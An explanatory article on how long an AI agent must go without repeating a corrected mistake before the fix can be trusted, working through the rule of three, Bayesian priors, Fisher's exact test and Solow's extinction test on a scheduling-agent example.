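# How long must an AI agent go without repeating a mistake before we believe it is fixed

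## What does it mean for an agent's mistake to be fixed?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, carries out tasks by taking actions as well as writing text. The model reads a request, picks a tool (such as a calendar, a database or a web browser), reads what the tool returns, and continues until it marks the task as done. Companies use agents to change code, process refunds and move bookings. Agents make mistakes in this work, and some of the mistakes recur. When someone corrects the agent and the mistake doesn't recur for a while, people stop worrying about it. How long they should wait before they stop worrying is a statistical question, which reliability engineers were asking about hardware long before AI agents existed.

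Suppose a scheduling agent books meetings for an office with staff in several countries. The office manager checks its last 120 bookings across time zones and finds that 6 of them (5%) put the meeting at the wrong hour for at least one attendee. The manager adds a rule to the agent's instructions telling it to look up each attendee's time zone offset for the date of the meeting before booking. The next booking is correct. This is almost no evidence that the rule works, because the agent was already getting 19 in 20 bookings right without it.

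### Why one success proves little

Ordinary software that converts a time wrongly once will usually make the same mistake again when given the same input, but a language model may not. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so two runs of the same request can diverge early and end in different actions. Operators can set a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the most likely token, but a hosted model can still give different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which an open model received one request 1,000 times at temperature zero and returned 80 different answers. The cause was variation in server load. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on load, and the batch size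 changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Once the engineers made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

Other sources of variation lie outside the model. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the same desktop tasks. One strong agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten. Removing the random draws helped two of the three models they tried and made the third worse. When the researchers clarified vague instructions by spelling out what would count as success, the share of tasks GPT-5 solved in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. Cosmetic changes to the environment lowered Claude's share from 61% to 56%.

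An agent can fail intermittently at a task it is able to do. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) counts 515 pairings of a model with a task in which the model both succeeded and failed under identical conditions, so a difference in ability doesn't explain the failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved only a little even as accuracy climbed. On *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test built from everyday office work, the best agent, Astra 6.2 max, solved 79 of 94 tasks at least once in three runs but only 47 in all three.

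In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks, including changes to travel bookings, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single runs and solved 47.5% of the tasks on all 20. If every task had carried the same 66.5% chance of success, the agent would have solved only about 3 tasks in 10,000 on all 20 runs. Its failures were instead concentrated in just over half the tasks, where it failed often. An agent's error rate therefore depends on the kind of situation, and its overall score is a poor guide to how often it will fail in a particular kind.

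### Where a correction can live

A correction is any change meant to stop the mistake. Where the change is made matters, because anything it leaves unchanged can still cause the mistake.

Objecting to an agent's mistake in conversation changes very little, because the objection disappears when the session ends and the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, stay the same. In an example from *Why Your AI Agent Keeps Making the Same Mistakes*, an agent guessed people's full names from their email handles, fixed the output when its user objected, and guessed again in the next session. Retrying the failed task stores even less information. A retry often succeeds, but as Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, it leaves the agent just as likely to repeat the mistake later.

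Most people therefore write the correction in an instruction or memory file that the agent loads at the start of every session, as was done for the scheduling agent. The rule becomes part of the model's input and shifts the probabilities of what it writes next, but the weights do not change, so the old tendency remains. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tells users of its coding agent that the model treats such files as context and tries to follow them, with no guarantee of strict compliance, and that adherence may drop once a file passes 200 lines. Phrasing also matters. In *Decision Context* (2026), agents followed corrections phrased as direct rules more consistently than retrieved descriptions of past corrections. Retrieval can also fail to find the right rule. A system that looks up rules by their similarity to the request will miss "include USD", which resembles none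 of the requests it should apply to.

A check in the surrounding software does not depend on the model following instructions. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, supports "hooks", which Anthropic describes as commands that run at fixed points rather than relying on the model to run them. For the scheduling agent, such a check might recompute every attendee's local time from a time zone database and reject the booking if any time doesn't match. The model would make the mistake as often as before, but the check would block it, provided the check's author had thought of the case. The error rate would then fall sharply in the calendar but not in the model's drafts, so anyone counting errors has to choose which of the two to measure.

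Further training changes the model's weights. According to *SIA* (2026), the surrounding software shapes how an agent searches, while weight updates change what the model knows. Edits to weights can miss related knowledge and harm general abilities, according to the survey of earlier work in *BaseRSI* (2026). Kansal and colleagues try to limit this harm by freezing the original weights and storing each lesson in a small add-on, which the system loads when a new task resembles the one that went wrong. Their agent performed worse with the wrong add-on than with none.

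Replacing the model changes every weight at once but leaves in place the instruction files and checks, which people wrote for the old model. If the mistake then stops, it may be hard to know why. People can compare two versions of a text file line by line, but tracing a difference in behaviour between two models can take further controlled experiments, as *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) observes. A new model can also bring back an old mistake. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. The company's models kept mentioning goblins in their metaphors because training for an optional "Nerdy" personality had rewarded it. OpenAI withdrew the personality, and mentions fell. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but the next model had started training before anyone found the cause, and mentions rose again in that model. OpenAI then added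 an instruction against them to its coding tool.

### Lower, tolerable or zero

People use the word "fixed" in three senses, and a record that establishes one of them can leave the others wide open.

People who call a mistake fixed often mean that it has become rarer. Showing this requires error rates from before and after the correction, with enough data in each period to rule out luck. The scheduling agent's 5% error rate is only an estimate from six errors in 120 bookings, and another 120 by the same uncorrected agent might easily have contained three errors, or ten. A fall from 5% to 2% would be an improvement, but it may not be enough, since an office making 60 such bookings a month would still see a meeting at the wrong hour in most months.

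A mistake can also count as fixed when it is rare enough to tolerate. The old error rate is then irrelevant. Someone has to set a tolerable rate, preferably before looking at the results, and the evidence has to show that the agent's error rate is below it. Tolerable rates vary enormously. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They also argue that the requirement should be stricter for more autonomous agents. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful when a person reviews its work but unacceptable when nobody does. Suppose the office in the example will tolerate one wrong booking in a hundred.

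In the strictest sense, a mistake is fixed when it can no longer happen, so the error rate is zero. Counting successes is a poor way to show this, because a mistake that happens once in a million bookings would almost certainly not appear in 60. The design of the system can give better evidence, for instance if every booking has to pass a check that reliably catches the mistake. A written rule gives much weaker evidence, because the model may not follow it.

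### Which errors count as the same mistake

A recurrence is a new instance of the same mistake after the correction, but researchers define "same" very differently. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated household, counts a failed interaction as repeated only if the agent performs the same action on the same object again, such as opening a container it already knows to be unusable. Trying another object of the same type does not count. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) is nearly as strict and requires a wrong answer with the same error signature on the same problem. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) uses a much looser definition, treating two failures as related when the written descriptions of the errors and their root causes score above 0.8 for similarity in meaning. By that standard, 115 of 142 failures were followed by at least one related failure, despite the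 lessons the agent had stored in between. An exact-match rule would presumably have found far fewer.

Time zone errors show why it is hard to decide what counts as the same mistake. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) sorted 200 wrong answers from Llama3-70B, now an old model. The model used the wrong offset for at least one place in 48% of them, mishandled daylight saving time in 25%, and had both offsets right but miscalculated the difference in 22%. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) also tests rarer cases: clock times that are skipped when the clocks go forward, times that occur twice when they go back, Kathmandu's offset of five hours and 45 minutes, and the international date line. Different models failed on different cases.

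Suppose the office manager defines the mistake as "forgot that London had changed its clocks". If the agent scheduled a call with Kathmandu for the wrong hour the following week, that would count as a new mistake, and the agent's record would show no repeats even though the rule had plainly failed. If the manager defines it as "scheduling error", a double-booked room counts as a repeat, although the rule had nothing to do with rooms. A workable definition between these two is "a booking across time zones that puts the meeting at the wrong hour for at least one attendee, whatever the reason". Even this definition groups together causes that the rule may not fix equally well, since looking up the offset helps a model that had the wrong one but does little for a model that subtracts badly.

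Grouping mistakes by symptom can also give a different answer from grouping them by cause. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a date-handling bug that kept returning in an app written with a coding agent, once because a repair had changed only one of two near-identical functions. Days later, a seemingly unrelated fault stopped users from tapping on search results. Meiklejohn counts both as the same failure because nobody had checked in either case that the code worked when it ran. OpenAI had similar difficulty deciding what to group with the goblins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls and pigeons turned out to be related, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

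An error can also disappear without being corrected. *KEEPER* (2026) tracks two false claims through an agent's running notes. One, about the agent's location, became correct and later became wrong again. The other, about the contents of a metal pot, became vague and then disappeared from the notes without being corrected. Similarly, a scheduling agent could stop making time zone errors only because it had stopped proposing meetings across time zones.

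### Sixty bookings without an error

Once we have defined the mistake, we can count the agent's chances to make it. An exposure is one occasion when the mistake could happen. In this example, each booking across time zones is an exposure, but a meeting within a single city is not. The error rate, p, is the probability of the mistake per exposure. We call its value before the correction the baseline rate and its value afterwards the residual rate.

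A clean run is the number n of exposures in a row without a recurrence. A quiet period is a stretch of time after the correction in which nobody observed a recurrence. People usually report quiet periods ("it hasn't done that for a month"), but if the agent made no bookings across time zones that month, its clean run is zero. A quiet period can also include wrong bookings that nobody noticed.

In the 30 days after the office manager wrote the rule (the quiet period), the scheduling agent made 60 bookings across time zones, all of them correct (a clean run of n = 60). At the baseline error rate of 5%, we would expect an average of three errors in 60 bookings. The manager wants to know whether the rule had any effect, whether the agent now gets fewer than one booking in a hundred wrong, and whether it is safe to stop checking or eventually delete the rule. Which of these questions can the manager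 answer from 60 correct bookings, and how many would be enough to answer the rest?

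## What does a run without the mistake prove about the error rate?

Sixty correct bookings in a row rule out some error rates but not others. If the corrected agent still got half its bookings wrong, it would have almost no chance of getting 60 right in a row, but if it got one in a thousand wrong, it would usually do so. Statisticians set a cutoff between these two rates, which depends on the length of the run and on how unlikely a run has to be before they call it implausible.

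### From a clean run to an upper bound

An agent with error rate p handles one exposure correctly with probability 1 − p. If p stays the same and one result doesn't affect the next, the probability of n correct exposures in a row is (1 − p)^n. For the scheduling agent, n is 60. At an error rate of 10%, its chance of a clean run would be 0.9^60, or about 0.2%. The chance would be 4.6% at an error rate of 5%, 30% at 2%, and 55% at 1%.

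The chance shrinks as the error rate rises but never quite reaches zero, so someone has to choose a cut-off. The usual choice is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent completes n bookings without the mistake, the upper bound on its error rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). An agent with any higher error rate would complete that many bookings without the mistake less than 5% of the time. For 60 bookings, 0.05^(1/60) is 0.951, so the upper bound is about 4.9%.

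The rule of three, which puts p at about 3/n, is a shortcut for doing this calculation in one's head. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3. For 60 bookings, the rule gives 5%. Its estimate is always slightly too high. With 20 exposures, it gives 15%, while the exact answer is 14%.

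A reader of Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* asked why the calculation uses 0.05 and not 0.95. Solving (1 − p)^60 = 0.95 gives an error rate of 0.085%. An agent with that rate would nearly always complete 60 bookings without an error, but an agent with ten times that rate would also do so more often than not. A clean run of 60 therefore doesn't show that the error rate is as low as 0.085%.

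The same equation, solved for n, gives the clean run needed to bring the upper bound down to a chosen rate.

| Upper bound | Shortest clean run | Rule of three | Time at 60 bookings a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 1 month |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 5 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | just over 4 years |

The scheduling agent has made just one more booking than the first row requires. Its upper bound of 4.9% is barely below the baseline rate of 5% and nearly five times the 1% that the office will tolerate. To lower the bound to 1%, the agent would need another 239 correct bookings in a row.

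Some records show only running time, not the number of exposures. If failures occur at random at a steady average rate of λ per day, the chance of seeing none in t days is e^(−λt). Setting this to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/t, the same rule with days in place of exposures. Thirty days without a wrong booking give an upper bound of 0.1 wrong bookings per day, or one every ten days. This agrees with the first calculation, since the agent makes two such bookings a day and 5% of two is 0.1. The bound in days is reliable only if the work arrives steadily.

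### A rule for surgeons

The rule of three became well known through medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" One of their examples compares two contrast agents used in radiology. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on the new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom reacted. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. The report is encouraging, but it can't show that the new agent is at least as safe as the old one.

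The idea is older than that paper. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, traces discussion of it in medical journals back to 1975 and describes its origin as unknown.

Surgeons particularly needed the rule in the 1990s, when keyhole surgery was spreading and some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life, yet the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on a single series like these. They also warned against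 treating a high upper bound as evidence that a surgeon is dangerous, since a small series gives a high bound even when the surgeon is safe.

### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound across all runs, not the probability that the scheduling agent's error rate is below 4.9%. Suppose 1,000 offices each write a rule that does nothing, so all 1,000 agents still get 5% of their bookings wrong, and each office checks 60 bookings. About 46 offices will find no errors and calculate an upper bound of 4.9%, which is too low. The other 954 or so will find at least one error and calculate a bound above 5%, which is correct. The bound is therefore correct in more than 95% of the offices, as it should be, even though it is wrong in every office that had a clean run.

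*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* defines the 95% as the method's success rate over many uses, so it does not describe the particular number that came out. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists applying the 95% to a single result among the common misreadings, and adds that even the long-run success rate holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. According to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, studies have found this mistake in every group they looked at, including experienced, well-educated people.

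The office manager can say that either the error rate is below 4.9% or the agent has had a lucky run that had at most a 5% chance of happening. Which is more likely depends on how often rules of this sort work, and the manager can't learn that from the 60 bookings.

### What to expect from the next sixty bookings

To attach a probability to the error rate itself, the manager first has to judge how plausible each rate was before the run. This judgment is called the prior distribution, and statistical methods that use one are called Bayesian. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible.

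Bayes' rule then multiplies the plausibility of each rate by the chance that it would have produced the record, (1 − p)^n, and rescales the results so that the total probability is 1. The resulting posterior distribution has density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, which is highest at zero and falls as p rises. The probability that the error rate is below any given p is 1 − (1 − p)^(n+1). Setting this to 0.95 and solving for p gives the earlier formula with n + 1 in place of n. For 60 clean bookings the answer is 4.8%, barely different from before. But the manager can now say there is a 95% probability that the error rate is below 4.8%, provided the uniform prior fairly described what anyone knew beforehand.

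The posterior also gives a prediction. An agent with error rate p gets through the next m exposures cleanly with probability (1 − p)^m. Averaging this over the posterior means integrating (n + 1)(1 − p)^(n+m) from 0 to 1, which gives

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The chance that the clean run continues through the next booking (m = 1) is 61/62, or 98.4%. For the next 60, a month's worth, it is 61/121, just over half. For the next 720, a year's worth, it is 61/781, or about 8%. A clean run of any length has about an even chance of continuing for as long again, so a wrong booking in the month after a clean one should be only mildly surprising.

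The average error rate under this posterior is 1/62, or 1.6%. If the manager treated that average as the agent's true rate, they would calculate a 38% chance of another 60 clean bookings. That is too low because the true rate may be well below the average, and very low rates make a long clean run much more likely.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the same result for software that runs continuously. If the software has run for t₀ hours without a failure, and we had no earlier opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the odds of doubling the run are again even. The paper deals with aircraft and other systems where a failure could kill people. Someone relying on the test record alone would have to watch such a system run for a billion hours without a failure before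 giving it an even chance of running for another billion.

### How much the prior matters

A uniform prior is a strange choice for the scheduling agent, though it sounds neutral. It puts half its weight on error rates above 50%. A manager who used it would be assuming, before seeing any bookings under the new rule, that the agent is as likely as not to get most of them wrong, even though it was getting 95% right without the rule.

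*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the prior can change the answer. For the contrast agent with no reactions in 167 patients, it replaces the uniform prior with one based on what doctors knew about the old agent. That prior had an average risk of 0.15%, the old agent's figure, and gave a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, there was a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.11%. With the uniform prior, the same patients had given a 95% bound of 1.8%, sixteen times as high.

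Switching to a different "neutral" prior doesn't solve the problem, because there are several and they give different bounds. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, puts extra weight on rates near 0 and near 100%. A clean run makes the high rates very unlikely but leaves the extra weight near zero, so the bound for 60 clean bookings is 3.1% instead of 4.8%. Winkler and colleagues found that priors with still more weight at the two ends can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. The choice among neutral priors matters when no errors have been recorded, though it hardly matters in many other problems.

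The manager can use the baseline rate to choose a prior. One reasonable prior has a mean of 5%, which amounts to expecting that the rule makes no difference on average, though it might help or harm. A convenient prior with this mean has a density proportional to (1 − p)^18, which is equivalent to adding 18 clean bookings to the uniform prior. It lowers the bound from 4.8% to 3.7%, which is still far from 1%.

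A more optimistic prior would get there, but then the optimism would be doing most of the work. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing and the requirement is an even chance of lasting a million. They looked for prior beliefs that would justify accepting the system on this evidence. One that just sufficed already gave the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before anyone had tested it. The thousand hours had moved the figure by four percentage points. (The priors in this section also give no weight to the possibility that the error rate is exactly zero, which changes the picture again.)

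### An upper bound is not a best guess

If someone asks the manager how often the agent gets bookings wrong, "4.9%" would be a poor answer, because it is the highest rate that is plausible given the record, not the most likely one. "Never" would also be a poor answer, even though the record shows no errors in 60 bookings.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, argue that the rule of three is too pessimistic for this purpose and propose 2/(5n) instead. They chose it because it approximates the estimate that minimizes the largest expected error. For 60 bookings, it gives 0.67%. Other methods give widely varying estimates.

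| Estimate from 60 clean bookings | Error rate | Wrong bookings expected in the next 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0% | 0 |
| Formula of Quigley and colleagues | 0.67% | 0.4 |
| Rate at which a clean run of 60 is a coin toss | 1.1% | 0.7 |
| Average under a uniform prior | 1.6% | 1.0 |
| 95% upper bound | 4.9% | 2.9 |

Reliability engineers commonly use the coin-toss figure, but *Zero Failure Calculations*, a manual page by the software company PTC, warns users not to read much into it. The figure is just the rate that would produce a clean record half the time, and quoting it doesn't mean someone is 50% confident of anything.

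Quigley and colleagues are right that an upper bound makes a bad estimate, and a sum of upper bounds is worse. If an office tracked ten kinds of mistake and added up their upper bounds, the total would be far more pessimistic than any single bound, because the agent is very unlikely to make all ten kinds at their highest plausible rates.

Using a cautiously high error rate can even lead us to underestimate a risk. Winkler and colleagues give the example of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. Treating that bound as the actual rate makes the disorder look less likely, giving the baby a 1.8% chance of having it, compared with 5.3% using the average of a carefully chosen posterior for the rate.

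But Quigley and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than their formula supports. In one of their examples, one in every 100 sepsis cases nationally ends in a death that faster treatment could have prevented. A hospital changes its procedures and then sees no such deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6%, so the hospital can't claim an improvement. The new formula gives an estimate of 0.8%, which Quigley and colleagues take as a sign that the risk has fallen. Yet if the risk had stayed at 1%, the hospital would still have had a 61% chance of seeing no preventable deaths in 50 patients. Their other example, about misplaced feeding tubes, has the same flaw, because the chance of seeing no errors at the old risk was also 61%. An estimate below the old rate doesn't show that the rate has changed if a record with no errors was likely even at the old rate.

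### Which cases belong in the count

The n in 3/n has to count exposures, and it is easy to count the wrong thing. A commenter on Cook's article was puzzled that 200 pages without a typo and 200 sentences without a typo both give a bound of 1.5%. Cook replied that these are bounds on different rates, one per page and one per sentence. Similarly, if the office manager counted attendees instead of bookings, n would be larger and the bound smaller, but it would be a bound on the error rate per attendee. The attendees also aren't independent, because one wrong offset can give several people in the same meeting the wrong time.

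Two studies from 2026 show the bound in use on AI systems. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) had language models translate plain descriptions of machines and processes into SysMLv2, a formal language that engineers use to design systems. A program checked each translation and sent any errors back to the model for repair until none remained. Four models each translated 151 descriptions, and all 604 cases ended in a translation that the program accepted. The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/604), gives an upper bound of 0.495% on the failure rate.

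That figure applies to the whole loop and not to the models alone, which produced an acceptable translation at the first attempt in only 51% of cases. The slowest case needed seven repairs. The figure also doesn't cover whether the translations were faithful to the descriptions, which the checker couldn't judge. LaVoie and colleagues limit the claim to descriptions like the ones they used. The right n may also be smaller than 604, because the four models worked on the same 151 descriptions. If the models tend to fail on the same descriptions, the cases are not independent. In the extreme case, where all four always succeed or fail together, the study has 151 independent cases and the bound rises to 2%.

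The other study, *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), did use the wrong count at first, and later corrected it. It tested "gates", automatic checks that decide whether an agent's work is finished, by running them on 271 altered versions of finished work to see whether any gate would accept bad work. None did. An earlier version of the paper used all 271 as the denominator and reported an upper bound of 1.4%. But 62 of the alterations were harmless, so a gate would have been right to accept them. Only the other 209 gave a gate the chance to make the mistake, which raises the bound to 1.8%. An outside reviewer spotted the error.

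(These figures come from the Wilson interval, a different formula, which for zero errors gives 3.84/(n + 3.84). It is somewhat more cautious than the rule of three, which happens to give 1.4% for the correct count of 209. Anyone comparing two bounds should check that they come from the same formula.)

The manager could make the same error on a larger scale with the scheduling agent's record. Adding 239 single-city meetings to the 60 bookings across time zones would bring the total to 299, and the agent would appear to have met the office's 1% standard, even though its mistake can't happen in a single-city meeting.

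Even with the corrected denominator, the 1.8% was not a good guide to how reliable the gates were. Bhardwaj and colleagues had already used the same kinds of alteration to find and repair 47 defects in the gates, so a clean result was to be expected. They then left the gates as they were and tried a new kind of damage, which kept a document's headings and other structure but removed the content underneath. The gates accepted 14 of 60 damaged versions, or 23%.

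## How long must the run be to show that the correction changed anything?

The least the office manager could claim for the rule is that the agent now gets bookings wrong less often than before. Programmers have the same difficulty checking fixes for bugs that appear only in some runs of a program. Paul McKenney, who works on the core of the Linux operating system, had such a bug in RCU, a mechanism that lets many processors read shared data while one of them changes it. His *Stupid RCU Tricks* explains how long to test before believing in a fix.

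Before the fix, testing produced about one "near miss" per hour, in which the timing went wrong but not badly enough to cause a failure. McKenney used ten-hour test runs to track down the cause. If near misses occur at random at a steady rate, a ten-hour run should produce about ten, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. A ten-hour run without a near miss is therefore very strong evidence that something has changed.

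A clean ten-hour run is much weaker evidence that the bug has gone. If a fix had cut the rate only tenfold, we would expect one near miss in ten hours, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−1), or 37%. McKenney therefore tested the proposed fix for 1,000 hours. Even after a hundredfold cut, we would expect ten near misses in that time, so a clean run is good evidence that the rate has fallen at least a hundredfold.

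### Measuring the run in gaps

The strength of the evidence depends on how long the clean run is compared with the average gap between mistakes before the correction. If the correction changed nothing, a run as long as g average gaps has a chance of about e^(−g) of being clean, which is 37% for one gap, 5% for three and 1% for 4.6. To show that the rate has fallen by at least some factor, we multiply the length by that factor, so showing at least a tenfold fall at the 5% level takes a clean run of 30 gaps.

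*Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), McKenney's book on programming for many processors, calculates how many clean runs are needed for tests that either pass or fail. A test that has been failing 10% of the time needs 44 clean runs to give 99% confidence that it has improved, and one that has been failing 1% of the time needs 458. A test that has been failing 30% of the time needs only 13 to show some improvement, but about 151 to show that its failure rate has fallen tenfold.

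Because rare failures need such long runs, McKenney looks for ways to make them more common, such as writing a harder test that provokes the bug more often, or counting near misses. The book describes what looks like the same RCU bug, which caused a real failure only about once in a hundred hours. Reaching 99% confidence in a fix would have taken almost 500 hours without a real failure. Near misses were about a hundred times as common, and by counting them McKenney found the cause in less than a week and gained confidence in the fix in less than a day.

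For the scheduling agent, a near miss might be a draft with the wrong hour that the agent corrects before it books. Counting such drafts would give the manager an answer sooner if the correction affects both drafts and bookings. But a rule that told the agent to recheck the hour just before booking could prevent every wrong booking and leave wrong drafts just as common.

### What sixty clean bookings show

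At the baseline error rate of 5%, the agent made a mistake once every 20 bookings on average, so a clean run of 60 is three times the average gap between mistakes. The table shows, for several possible effects of the rule, the exact chance of a clean run of 60 and how long a clean run must be for its chance to fall below 5%.

| Effect of the rule | Error rate afterwards | Chance of 60 clean bookings | Clean run needed |
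|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| Halves the rate | 2.5% | 22% | 119 |
| Cuts it to a fifth | 1% | 55% | 299 |
| Cuts it to a tenth | 0.5% | 74% | 598 |

If the baseline was 5%, the manager has just enough evidence to say that the rule made a difference. (This is the same calculation that put the upper bound at 4.9%.) But a rule that only halved the error rate would produce an error-free month more than one time in five, and the office would still get a booking wrong about every three weeks.

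The 4.6% is the chance of a clean run if the rule is useless, not the chance that the rule is useless. McKenney confuses the two in *Is Parallel Programming Hard*, writing that after 44 clean runs there is a 99% probability that the fix was a real improvement. The probability that a fix worked also depends on how often such fixes work. Suppose half of all rules like the manager's stop the mistake completely and the other half do nothing. After 60 clean bookings, the chance that this rule does nothing is 4.4%. If only one rule in ten works, the chance is 29%.

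A run can include failures and still show an improvement. In another of McKenney's examples, a test that used to fail about once an hour fails twice in the 24 hours after a fix. If the fix had changed nothing, the chance of two or fewer failures would be about one in 80 million. The manager can tolerate far fewer errors because 60 bookings is a short run. If one of the 60 had been wrong, the chance of doing at least that well would have been 19% even if the rule had no effect.

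### When the baseline is uncertain

So far we have treated the 5% baseline as exact, but it comes from only six errors. If the true rate was 8%, the chance of a clean run of 60 with a useless rule was 0.7%. If it was 3%, the chance was 16%. McKenney says that people normally don't know their failure rate to within 10%, and an estimate from six errors is much less precise than that.

Fisher's exact test avoids the problem by comparing the two records directly, without assuming any particular baseline rate. The agent made 180 bookings in all and got six wrong. If the rule made no difference, those six errors could have fallen anywhere among the 180. The chance that all six fell among the first 120 is

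(120/180) × (119/179) × (118/178) × (117/177) × (116/176) × (115/175) = 8.4%

This is nearly twice the earlier figure and no longer below the usual 5% cut-off. The manager would need 77 clean bookings to get below it, instead of 59. The test is also one-sided, so it checks only for an improvement. A manager who thought the rule could just as easily have done harm should use the two-sided version, which gives 18%.

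Often nobody has counted the bookings, and the only record is a list of dates on which someone noticed a mistake. Biologists have a similar record when deciding whether a species is extinct. They used to use rules of thumb, such as declaring a species extinct after 50 years without a sighting. As Smith and Solow point out in *Missing and presumed lost*, the coelacanth went unrecorded for all of human history until someone found a living one in 1938.

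Andrew Solow published a simple test for such records in 1993. Suppose there were n sightings by day t and none from then until day T. If the sighting rate never changed, each sighting was equally likely to fall on any of the T days, so each had a chance of t/T of falling in the first t. The chance that all n did so is

(t/T)^n

The scheduling agent made its 120 baseline bookings over 60 days, at two a day, then went 30 days without repeating the mistake. The formula gives (60/90)^6, or 8.8%, close to the result of Fisher's test. You can use the formula without knowing the error rate, but only if bookings arrive steadily.

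Smith and Solow apply the test to the Caribbean monk seal, which was sighted in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952. They don't count the first sighting because the record starts with it by definition. The other four all fall in the first 37 of 96 years. If the sighting rate had stayed constant, the chance of that would be (37/96)^4, or 2.2%, which suggests the seal is extinct. But if sightings were already becoming rarer before 1952, that chance rises to 17%. Smith and Solow find no sign of such a decline, though it would be hard to detect from only five sightings. An agent's error rate could also have been falling before anyone wrote a rule, perhaps because colleagues had learned to word their requests more clearly.

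In the extinction test, t is the date of the last sighting, because nobody knows when the species died out. The manager knows when the rule began and should use that date instead. Suppose the last of the six mistakes happened on day 55. Using 55 in the formula would lower the result from 8.8% to 5.2%, but only by counting the five days without mistakes before the rule began as evidence that the rule worked.

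The fewer mistakes the agent made before the correction, the longer the quiet period has to be. Setting (t/T)^n to 0.05 gives the required length, which the table expresses in average gaps between mistakes (t divided by n).

| Mistakes before the correction | Quiet period needed, in average gaps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 3.5 |
| Very many | 3.0 |

A quiet run of three average gaps is enough only when the baseline is very well established. The scheduling agent, with six mistakes and an average gap of ten days, needs 39 quiet days. People often correct an agent after its first mistake, which leaves them very little data for comparison. If an agent makes its first mistake on day 20 and someone corrects it that day, it must go another 380 days without a mistake before the quiet run alone is convincing evidence of any change.

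Antithesis, a company that looks for rare bugs by running software many times under simulated faults, accounts for this uncertainty in its customer reports. In its example, a bug has appeared once in 195 hours of testing. If the average gap were exactly 195 hours, the unfixed bug would have a 36% chance of not appearing in another 200 hours. Antithesis also accounts for the rate being estimated from a single event, which raises the chance to 49%, the same as Solow's formula gives for one mistake (195/395). The chance falls below 6%, a level the company marks on its sample graph, after three clean 200-hour runs by the first method and after 16 by the second.

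### Corrections follow bad spells

These tests assume that the manager would have written the rule regardless of how the 120 bookings turned out. But people more often write a correction because an agent has just done badly, so its record before the correction makes it look worse than it usually is.

Suppose a colleague complained about a wrong booking, and the manager responded by checking the last 120 bookings. The wrong one was certain to be among them, so it isn't evidence of how common such errors are, just as the first seal sighting gave Smith and Solow no evidence of how often people saw seals. If we leave it out, five mistakes remain, and the 8.8% rises to 13%.

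The manager may also have looked only because several wrong bookings had come close together. An agent with a steady error rate of 3% makes six or more errors in about 15% of stretches of 120 bookings. This office goes through six such stretches a year, so the chance of at least one that bad in a year is 63%. A manager who waits for a bad stretch before acting will probably get one, estimate the error rate at 5% or more, and write a rule. The agent will then usually make fewer errors in the next stretch, even if the rule has no effect.

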